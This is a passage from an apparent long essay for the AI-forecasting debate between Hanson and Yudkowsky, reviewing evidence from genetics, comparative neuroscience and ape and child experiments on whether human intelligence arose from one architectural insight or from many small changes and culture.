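Birds and mammals started with many of the same components and separately assembled them into circuits that do similar work. That supports Shulman and Bostrom's point that brains of this kind probably required no extraordinarily hard step, though the shared neurons could be the sort of lucky inheritance they warned about. Octopuses are a more independent case. They have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms, and a brain laid out quite differently, yet they can open jars and find their way through mazes. The bird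 evidence is discouraging for an AI project that hopes to profit from a secret design, because competitors can also expect to find a good design that turns up repeatedly in different forms.

None of this bears on the step from ape to human, and other clever animals may have had particular reasons for going no further. Birds may have been held back because flight limits how heavy a brain can be. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and the mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so each animal has to learn everything for itself. If Hanson and Cannell are right about culture, we would expect this to hold octopuses back. But octopuses have so few neurons outside their arms that they might have gone no further even with parents to teach them.

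## Genes: how many changes separate human brains from ape brains, and what they do

Researchers can investigate whether a few genetic changes with large effects or hundreds with small effects produced the human brain by counting the differences between human and ape DNA, estimating when some of them arose, and putting a few into mice, monkeys or lab-grown tissue. Counting is the least informative step, because most of the differences probably do nothing.

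### Millions of differences, few that matter

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presented nearly gapless genomes of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a gibbon. Earlier comparisons had left out the most repetitive DNA. Where human and chimpanzee DNA lines up, a little over 1% of the letters differ, or about 35 million. But between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with the others, partly because evolution has copied, deleted or rearranged whole segments, and partly because repeats are hard for software to align. Yoo and colleagues estimate that each ape species has gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes relative to humans.

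These numbers are a poor measure of ability, since a mutation with no effect can still spread by luck. A population of *N* people has 2*N* copies of each gene, so a new neutral mutation has a 1 in 2*N* chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. A bigger population makes this less likely but produces more mutations, and the two effects cancel out. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at the rate they arise in a single copy of the genome, about 35 per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that comes to more than eight million in the human line without selection. The chimpanzee line will have collected a similar number, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from variation that already existed among the common ancestors, whose population Yoo and colleagues estimate was large.

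The review *Keeping the balance* gives a narrower count of 856 genes with changes specific to the human lineage, 71 of them involved in the nervous system. Some of the changes in those 71 genes may be neutral too, so the number of improvements could differ from 71. The protein-coding parts of brain genes are mostly very similar in humans and other primates, so much of the difference may lie in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

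### Why the genome cannot hold a wiring diagram

The size of the genome also limits what kind of redesign is possible. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the human genome with that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome that could store a full table of their connections many times over. The human genome is only about ten times as large, with a capacity of roughly 10⁹ bits, but the cortex has over ten billion neurons. It takes about 33 bits to identify one neuron among ten billion, so with a few thousand connections per neuron, a complete list would need around 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more than the genome can hold.

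The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to cells with this marker on their surface". To test how much ability such rules could encode, Shuvaev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, with about 2,000 parameters, to serve as its genome. This smaller network took the labels of any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. A digit network built this way got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for the fully trained original.

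However, the compressed rules did not make the network a better learner. In a similar test with photographs, it started ahead but then learned no faster. A genome for digits slightly hindered learning to recognise clothes. Among the rules for photographs, those for the first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers, but those for the last two hindered it. The experiment used standard AI training instead of evolution, so it shows only that a small genome can carry a good deal of specific skill.

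The amount of genetic change in the human line limits how detailed a human-specific brain design could be, but not how powerful. Specifying a single-letter change takes about 33 bits, most of them to give its position. If 10,000 such changes affected the brain, which is a generous guess, the whole list would fit into about 40 kilobytes, the size of a 7,000-word text file. That is far too little to specify a new wiring diagram, but plenty for new developmental rules. Since one such rule can apply to billions of cells, a small genetic change may affect the whole cortex.

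### Genes that make more neurons

The neurons of the cortex come from progenitor cells in the fetal brain, which can divide to make more progenitors or turn into neurons. An extra round of progenitor doubling would give twice as many neurons. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so one or two extra rounds could account for the difference.

ARHGAP11B, a gene only humans have, affects this process. It began about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. According to the review *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a later mutation gave its protein a new ending, and the protein alters the metabolism of progenitors so that more of them keep dividing. Another review, *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification*, describes experiments in which the gene increased the number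 of progenitors in mouse embryos and made some of their normally smooth brains fold, an effect that depended on the mutation.

Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, added the gene to ferrets, whose brains are naturally folded. The ferrets produced more of a progenitor type that is abundant in humans, made neurons for longer and ended up with more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) found that marmoset fetuses with the gene had a larger and more folded cortex. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, used organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids increased the number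 of progenitors, and interfering with it in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level.

This evidence is unusually consistent, but the timing is a problem. If the gene appeared five million years ago, brains stayed close to chimpanzee size for another two or three million years. Either the crucial mutation came much later, or the gene could not enlarge the brain without other changes.

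NOTCH2NL is a group of three working genes that arose from partial copies of an older gene, NOTCH2. Other apes have similar sequences, but these do not seem to produce a working protein. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* describes how the human versions make progenitors copy themselves more often and become neurons later, which results in more neurons. Experiments differ on which progenitors the genes affect. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that one version of the gene multiplied a later type of progenitor in mice, while another had no effect on that type and acted on cells at an earlier stage.

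Losing or gaining a stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes is also associated with changes in head size. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports unusually small heads in 72% of people with a deletion and unusually large ones in 42% of people with a duplication, though other genes in the same stretch may contribute. Both changes are associated with neurological disorders, and *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that later evolution reduced the amount of protein these genes make, so more is not simply better. That looks more like tuning of protein levels than a series of inventions.

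### A gene that changes connections

SRGAP2C comes closer to an architectural change. It is an incomplete copy of SRGAP2, a gene that limits the number of synapses on a neuron and helps them mature. The copy blocks the original, so neurons form more synapses, and those synapses take longer to mature.

In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues gave mice the gene and traced the inputs to individual neurons in the upper cortex. These neurons received more connections from other parts of the cortex, but no more from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. They also responded more reliably when something touched the whiskers. The researchers then trained 20 ordinary mice and 18 with the gene to tell two rough textures apart with their whiskers. Over 50 daily sessions, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points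 a session in the mice with the gene and 0.4 in the others.

So one gene can rebalance connections across the cortex and speed up learning. But the mice learned only one kind of task, which relied on touch, and nobody knows whether they would have been better at unrelated tasks.

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put SRGAP2C into macaques. The animals' brains were smaller than those of ordinary macaques in early infancy, but were still growing at three years old, after ordinary macaques' brains had stopped. The modified monkeys were slower than ordinary ones at picking food out of small holes at three to four years old, but faster and more successful at seven to eight. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the slow development of humans, whose synapses take roughly five to ten years to form, compared with only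 months in macaques, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*. A longer period of growth may give experience more time to shape the brain, which would help a species that depends on culture. But the study compared only four modified monkeys with four ordinary ones, so the differences in behaviour could easily be due to chance.

### Switches that changed quickly

Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed through most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in the human line. Most do not encode proteins, and many are enhancers, which increase the activity of nearby genes. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the number catalogued at nearly 2,700. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, estimate that about half are active in the developing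 nervous system. The function of most of these is unknown.

The best-studied switch is HARE5. In 2015 researchers found that mouse embryos with the human version had faster-dividing progenitors and a larger cortex than those with the chimpanzee version. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the team had not controlled for where in the genome the extra DNA landed, which can affect how active it is. Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, edited the mouse's own copy instead and again found that the human version led to more progenitors and neurons. Four single-letter changes made the switch stronger.

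HAR123, a genetic switch, seems to affect flexible thinking. Mice without it had trouble adjusting when the rules of a task changed, according to Neuroscience News' *Genetic Switch May Be Key to Human Brain's Unique Abilities* (2025). But all mammals have this switch, so removing it from mice doesn't show what the human changes to it added. The human and chimpanzee versions differed only subtly in their effects on developing neurons. Such modest results are common. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compared two other human switches with their chimpanzee counterparts in organoids and found the chimpanzee versions slightly weaker, but not significantly so.

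Many regulatory changes are also much older than humans. *Integrative Omics Reveals Rapidly Evolving Regulatory Sequences Driving Primate Brain Evolution* traces a large number to the ancestor of monkeys and apes, and the study of neuron counts by Kverková and colleagues places a major shift at the same point. Some of the changes that led to human brains therefore happened tens of millions of years before there were hominins.

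### FOXP2, the supposed language gene

FOXP2 was once the most promising candidate for a single gene that made people human. In 2001 geneticists traced severe speech and language problems in a British family to a mutation in FOXP2. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee version by only two amino acids. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues argued that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years.

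Their evidence was the pattern of variation around the gene. When selection spreads a variant quickly, neighbouring DNA spreads with it and replaces most of the older variation nearby. New mutations then appear but are rare at first. A recent sweep of this kind would have fit Richard Klein's theory that a late mutation made modern language possible.

Two later findings undermined this idea. In 2007 researchers found the same two changes in Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours long before the proposed sweep. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues analysed a much larger and more diverse set of genomes and found no sign of a recent sweep. Population growth, like a sweep, leaves many rare variants. They traced the original signal to the make-up of the 2002 sample, which included few Africans.

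The FOXP2 gene still matters for speech, and mice with the human version show changes in learning and in the connections between neurons. But according to *FOXP2*, one of the two changes in the human version also evolved separately in some carnivores and bats, so that change alone cannot be enough for language. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* suggests that language came from several changes, each with a fairly subtle effect.

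### What separates us from Neanderthals

The list of genetic changes since our ancestors split from those of Neanderthals, around 600,000 years ago, is shorter. According to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*, fewer than a hundred proteins acquired a change that seemed to have reached everyone alive today, though changes in regulatory DNA may matter as much. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) checked 37 supposedly universal changes in about 450,000 British volunteers and found people with the older version at 17 of them, which shortens the list further.

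This makes it possible to test a claim about the gene TKTL1. The modern version's protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version produced many more progenitors and neurons in animal embryos and organoids, and suggested that it had helped enlarge the frontal lobe. Molz and colleagues found 62 volunteers with the Neanderthal version. The five unrelated carriers with brain scans had frontal lobes of ordinary surface area and thickness. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, so men with the Neanderthal version have no modern copy to compensate, yet four of the nine such men in the education comparison had degrees.

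The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and some other process may make up for the difference as the brain grows. But if this one change had been central to modern intelligence, some sign of its effect should have been visible. The result also limits what we can conclude from the other experiments, since a large effect on progenitors in a dish or an embryo may leave little trace in an adult.

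NOVA1, which helps neurons process the messages from other genes, is another candidate. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, report that all but six of about 650,000 human sequences in a database had the modern version. Mice given the modern version made calls that differed slightly in pitch and complexity. Their brain size relative to body size, their spatial memory and the number of their calls were normal, and mother mice showed no preference between recordings of pups with and without it. Tajima and colleagues think the change may have contributed to spoken language, but they estimate its advantage at only 0.08%, so it would typically have taken hundreds of thousands of years to spread. Experiments on organoids have given conflicting results, and Molz and colleagues note that the link to language will remain speculative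 without data on how human carriers of the older version speak.

### Many small changes, or one design in many pieces?

The table lists the main candidates in rough order of age. The dates are uncertain, some by a million years or more.

| Gene or switch | Approximate date of the human change | Main effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | 5 million years ago, with a crucial mutation later | More neurons, especially in the upper cortex |
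| NOTCH2NL | 3 to 4 million years ago | More neurons, after a delay |
| SRGAP2C | 2.4 million years ago | Slower maturation and more connections within the cortex |
| HARE5 | After the split from chimpanzees | More neurons |
| FOXP2 | Before the split from Neanderthals | Altered circuits and learning |
| TKTL1 | Within the last 600,000 years | More neurons in the laboratory, with no clear effect in living carriers |
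| NOVA1 | Within the last 600,000 years | Altered calls in mice |

No experiment has shown that any of these changes produces general intelligence. Several increase the number of neurons, as the scaling view predicts, but the choice of genes may favor that result. Researchers often chose genes because they were active in progenitors, which are much easier to count than changes in brain architecture. The large number of switches with slight effects fits Hanson's toolbox, and the short list of protein changes since the Neanderthal split gives some support to his cultural threshold. Neanderthals also made complex tools, so changes unique to our species cannot explain the whole rise in toolmaking after 600,000 years ago.

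A gene that makes more neurons could also change the brain's architecture and how it computes. In ferrets, ARHGAP11B adds neurons mainly to the upper layers of the cortex, which carry many of the signals between cortical areas. Enlarging these layers more than the other layers changes the balance between processing within an area and combining information from several. A longer period of neuron production may also change which cells are available when connections form.

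The lack of a key gene also doesn't rule out an important new design. Suppose a better circuit needed ten changes to ten switches. Researchers who put them into mice one at a time might find ten tiny effects and never see the circuit work. Testing combinations would be hopeless without a good theory, because 2,700 accelerated regions form more than 3.6 million pairs and far more groups of three. Mice may also lack other things the human circuit needs.

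But selection is poor at assembling parts that work only together, so most of the ten changes must have helped a little on their own, or spread by chance, before the full circuit existed. The last change might then have brought a large gain, as in Yudkowsky's idea of a missing part, but only to a lineage that already had the other nine.

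## Behavioural tests of apes and children: individual intelligence or culture?

If human intelligence came from a better circuit, a single human should outperform apes on many kinds of problem, including ones the human was never taught to solve. Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich would expect a narrower advantage, because they think hominins became somewhat better at learning from one another and accumulated knowledge produced most of the remaining difference. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these explanations by giving apes and young children the same tests.

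### How better copying could look like a leap

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson adds only that language made human culture more precise and portable than chimpanzee culture, and that free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Henrich, building on work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gives a fuller account of what came first. The philosopher Joseph Heath explains in *Harari vs. Henrich* that the original change was a small one, in which infants began to copy exactly what others did, even when they didn't understand it. This allowed human techniques to become much more complicated than anyone could have devised alone. A chimpanzee's techniques can't, because it tends to notice what another has achieved and then work out its own way of doing it.

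Copying a procedure without understanding it can be safer than reasoning about which steps matter. Henrich's example, discussed in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, is a ten-step procedure for removing cyanide from cassava. The poisoning can take years to show, so a clever cook who dropped a step that seemed useless would notice nothing wrong. Children seem to copy in this way. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some pointless steps. When the box was transparent and the steps were visibly pointless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them.

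Henrich thinks this change started the feedback between culture and brain growth, and that large brains are therefore mainly a result of culture. This reverses the traditional view that large brains led to culture. Heath, who admires the theory, says that none of this is settled.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) turned this feedback into a mathematical model. A later simulation, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020), also produced runaway growth, but only if the animals started with some minimum ability to learn both alone and from others, and occasionally invented something useful and hard to learn. The 2018 model has similar preconditions, including clever ancestors. So even in models built to test the culture explanation, individual ability helps to start the process. Ben-Dor and Barkai also treat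 culture as amplifying a trend in human evolution, not setting its direction.

A made-up example shows why crossing such a threshold could look like a leap in intelligence. Suppose each generation remembers a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and adds one invention. Its knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) inventions, which is two if it remembers half, ten if it remembers 90% and a hundred if it remembers 99%. Suppose also that knowledge helps people invent, so that every hundred things known lead to two more in each generation. The knowledge of a group that remembers 97% still levels off, at a hundred inventions, but that of a group that remembers 99% grows without limit, by about 1% a generation. After 25,000 years the second group knows some 40,000 times as much as the first, though its members remember only two percentage points more of what they were taught.

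The arithmetic is the same as in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies down or grows depending on whether each neutron produces, on average, slightly less or slightly more than one other. Anyone who compared the two groups at the end would naturally suppose their brains were very different. But the first group would have crossed the same threshold if it had stayed equally forgetful and become a little more inventive, so the example doesn't favour culture over cleverness as the cause.

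Henrich's best-known evidence against raw intelligence as the explanation for human success concerns lost European explorers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his book *The Secret of Our Success* retells several of these stories, in which the explorers usually starved in places where local foragers had lived well for generations. In *What makes us smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude that human brilliance comes from sharing information over generations rather than from innate brainpower. The stories show that one person's intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge. But they only compare people with other people, so they can't show whether a chimpanzee could have used the foragers' knowledge if someone had offered it.

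### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the best-known direct comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities, and understanding tools and simple causes. The social tasks involved learning a solution by watching, giving and following signals, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

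| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

This is very close to what the culture explanation predicts, and Herrmann and colleagues took it as strong support. But both averages depend heavily on a few trials. "Learning by watching" was a single task with three trials, yet it counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20.

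The tie on physical tasks is also less reliable than it looks. One causal task was a single trial in which the subject had to rake in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and toddlers 23%. The children did better on all three other causal tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Without the stick task, the children averaged 80% on causal tasks and the chimpanzees 63%. Subjects could also score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would tend to hide differences in physical understanding.

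Herrmann and colleagues offered a second interpretation in light of the causal results. Humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The researchers suspect that this ability evolved for understanding minds and later extended to objects. If so, it would be much closer to an architectural insight than a talent for imitation is, because it would help with physical problems as well as social ones.

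The age gap also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, whose brains still had years of growth ahead. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers to compare the species before school could make a difference. Older children do far better than apes on physical problems. In the culture explanation, this is because of what they learn, but some of the advantage could come from a better brain maturing. Separating the two would require testing a child who grew up without culture, and no one can run that experiment.

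### Does schooling or upbringing explain the difference?

Testing children before they start school rules out the effects of lessons in reading and arithmetic, but not of the rest of their upbringing. The toddlers had been using language for about a year and had spent their lives among people who pointed at things and handed them toys. In the tests they sat near a parent and faced an adult of their own species. Thinking as a Hobby (2008), a personal blog, objected that the testers also spoke to the children, and speculated that the children would have done much worse if the testers had not spoken.

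Herrmann and colleagues had partial answers. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did no better when their partner was another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to their social scores. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live with humans. So a species can evidently become good at this sort of social test without becoming more intelligent in general.

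David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued for years that such comparisons confound species with upbringing, since the children come from families and the apes usually from institutions. This could bias the results in either direction, because apes that grow up without their mothers may learn less from others, while contact with people may make them better at human tests. Researchers call apes "enculturated" if people raised them much as they would a child. Kanzi, an enculturated bonobo, followed unfamiliar spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old girl in tests published in 1993, and later learned to strike sharp flakes from stone.

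Ordinary captivity doesn't have that effect. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) describes four sanctuary chimpanzees who failed to learn the skill under six conditions, including full demonstrations by people. Some of them may have had a lot of human contact when young. Upbringing therefore accounts for some of the gap, but no ape raised in a human home has learned most of what a child learns there. Something in apes must limit how much they learn from human culture. That could be weak copying, weak reasoning or both.

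### Is there a general ability that some species have more of?

Herrmann and colleagues' results seem to count against general intelligence, but Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik argued in 2017 that it isn't unique to humans. Within several species, especially rodents and primates, individuals that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Primate species that are good at one kind of problem are also often good at the rest. Burkart and colleagues proposed a cultural origin for this, in which selection favours a general ability to learn in animals that learn a lot from others, because those animals get more use out of it.

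The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed even for a single set of tests. When Herrmann's team analysed individual scores in 2010, they found no single general factor in either chimpanzees or children. Hopkins and colleagues gave the same tests to 99 other chimpanzees and in 2014 reported a general factor that was partly inherited.

Some critics object that positive correlations do not require any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson explained why in 1916. Suppose a mind has 1,000 tiny independent processes, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, half of those each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Since all the tests correlate, a statistician will find a strong general factor even though no part of the mind is general, just as in Hanson's toolbox. Other critics suspect that many of the tests mostly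 measure simple learning by association, or complain that the debate neglects birds.

Even a real general factor would be weak evidence of how humans came to differ from apes. A factor summarises how scores vary together, and more neurons, a better circuit or many small refinements could each raise it.

### A box that gets harder

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a three-stage puzzle box to find out what allows knowledge to build up. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

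After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, working in small groups, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The children also behaved quite differently. They told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied each other's movements and gave away 215 stickers. No chimpanzee or capuchin volunteered food, and chimpanzee mothers took more from their young than their young took from them.

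All 15 children who reached the last stage had at least some help from teaching, gifts or copying, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had none. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the children's success. They argued that a clever child might imitate more, but cleverness would not explain why other children taught that child or gave them stickers. They also tested several other explanations for the animals' failure, such as theft by onlookers or dominant individuals monopolising the box, and found little support for any of them.

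The experiment tested children only in groups. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) tested 35 children alone with the same box, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the final stage with no one to copy, compared with 15 of the 35 children in groups, but the difference could be due to chance. Groups mainly helped children get started. In groups, 27 children solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those who worked alone.

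Some researchers call culture cumulative whenever a skill improves as it passes from one individual to another. Others require the result to be something no individual could have invented, and Reindl and colleagues concluded that the box was too easy by that standard. Their experiment was meant to check a study of culture, but the result also matters for the comparison with apes. A quarter of the lone children did in 20 minutes what only one chimpanzee in 33 had done in 30 hours, so social learning can't be the whole difference. Part of the difference may be familiarity, since a child in an English nursery has met plenty of buttons and dials. The result is still some of the best evidence here for a human advantage in individual problem-solving.

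Dean and colleagues' second experiment points the other way. They trained one female chimpanzee from each of four more groups to open all three stages. The trained females did so proficiently, but their companions hardly improved. Chimpanzees could evidently perform the whole sequence but mostly failed to learn it by watching. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, Horner thought that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, but that the data did not show it was completely absent in chimpanzees.

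### Learning what one could not invent

Some researchers go further and argue that apes never copy know-how. They think an ape that sees others at a termite mound learns where the termites are and that they are worth getting, then works out the technique on its own. They conclude that ape culture is limited to what a single ape could discover.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. None of them succeeded in three months with the machine and plenty of balls, and staff found no balls inside it during the next eight months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups,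 in eight short sessions. Within two months, 14 of their companions had learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes.

The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it tended to learn, which is hard to explain if each chimpanzee worked out the method on its own. However, the conditions changed in the second phase, when the machine stood by the building where the chimpanzees came to be fed and an experimenter supplied the peanuts. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also accept that those that succeeded may have learned what to use and where to put it without copying the movements. Most chimpanzees never learned, and one female, Renate, watched 406 successes without succeeding herself.

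*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result on the same day. To get sugar water from a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. Both periods are longer than the about eight days for which a bumblebee typically forages. The demonstrators did not learn the first step until the researchers put an extra reward under the blue tab. But five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without getting a reward for the first step.

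Some demonstrator bees pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one movement. All five learners had followed squeezers. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee close behind a squeezing demonstrator ends up squeezing too, which joins the two steps into one action with a reward at the end. The bee would not need to imitate anything or understand what the tabs do.

Learning something too hard to invent therefore doesn't require a human-like mind, and even invertebrates can do it. If culture does have a threshold, it must lie in how reliably animals learn from each other, how much they can learn or how far they can build on what they learn. The bee evidence counts against the view that this sort of learning was the single breakthrough that made people human. It is consistent with Hanson's view, since he expects culture to bring only minor benefits until there is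 enough of it.

### Accumulation that does not stop

*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) accepts that other animals accumulate culture, but argues that only human culture is open-ended. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of leafcutter ants. Each new queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs also spread between groups and become more complex. But these traditions eventually reach a limit. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* adds that they affect only a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human culture keeps spreading into new ones.

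Morgan and Feldman's proposed explanation is a limit on individual thinking. Animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals within goals. To make his sons' breakfast, for example, Morgan has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the result. Each of these is a goal with its own steps, and the steps must come in the right order. If animals do find this hard, even perfect copying would achieve little, because they would have no complicated ideas to pass on.

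This is only a hypothesis, but it makes the choice between culture and individual intelligence seem less clear-cut. An ability to handle goals within goals would help with cooking, toolmaking, planning a journey and probably grammar. If a reorganisation of the brain made this ability possible, that reorganisation would be an architectural insight, and open-ended culture would be its main consequence.

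### Can the gain happen again?

For the AI debate, the most important question about a cultural threshold is whether crossing it was a one-time gain. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously enough to write out both sides as a series of replies and counter-replies.

The first reply is that communication and individual ability depend on each other. If chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would communicate better than people do, but they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. No one has tested this, but it is plausible because apes raised in human homes fail to learn most of what children learn. If what a species achieves is something like ability multiplied by sharing, there is no correct way to divide the credit between the two, just as there is no correct way to divide credit for a field's area between its length and its width.

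Algebra is a questionable test of brain design, though. Yudkowsky points out that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and that some probably never could. He also argues that all healthy people share the same complex mental machinery. If so, differences in architecture probably don't explain why some people can learn it and others can't, and they might not explain a chimpanzee's failure either.

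A second form of the objection concerns a threshold of generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable, so no greater generality is possible. Yudkowsky finds this much weaker than the argument from communication. With endless time and paper, a person who can't grasp linear algebra could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, step by step. The person still wouldn't understand the subject, even though the simulated von Neumann would. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes following rules from having ideas suited to the problem, and he sees plenty of room for minds with better ideas.

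Even if humans are only 1% of the way past the communication threshold, as he suggests, they could already have gained most of the benefit. Suppose a population of 100 million people achieves as much as the number of minds it can effectively combine. That number is one with no sharing, a million with 1% sharing, and 100 million with perfect sharing. The first 1% multiplies achievement by a million, and the remaining 99% only by a hundred. Yudkowsky gives a similar example against his own position, and his point about the printing press is part of his answer.

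Yudkowsky's most general reply is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He sees no reason for them to stop with a species as young as ours. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks humans are the limit of what minds can do, but not to Hanson, who expects improvements to continue and doubts only that many of them are huge. If most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from crossing one threshold, the size of that gap is poor evidence of how large the next improvement will be. Yudkowsky accepts that records of growth alone can hardly settle whether such thresholds exist.

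### Is a capacity for culture an architectural insight?

By the definition used so far, it could be. A brain that copies others faithfully does better at hunting, cooking, toolmaking and anything else that somebody nearby has worked out. If faithful copying required a new arrangement of circuits, it was a change of organisation that helped with many tasks. But it may only have required more interest in other people, a longer childhood and stronger versions of connections that apes already have. Hanson could accept that description without changing his position much, since he has always allowed for modest improvements in imitation and in control of the hands and voice.

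Even if better copying was an architectural insight, it was only one, not a dense sequence. According to Heath, the theory is appealing because a single small change accounts for culture, cooperation, language and intelligence in turn. Anyone who argues for several changes has to show that language or nested goals, for example, needed a separate redesign and did not follow from better copying.

New experiments could separate the two accounts better than existing ones do. Researchers could train some apes on a task that becomes steadily more complicated, with longer sequences and more goals inside goals, for as long as the apes keep improving. That would show how complex a skill an ape can master. Untrained apes could then watch the trained ones, which would show how much of the skill passes from one ape to another. If the trained apes mastered long, nested procedures that their companions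 could not pick up, poor copying would be the main obstacle, as Henrich's account suggests. If even the trained apes stopped improving after a few levels of nesting, the limit would lie in the individual mind.

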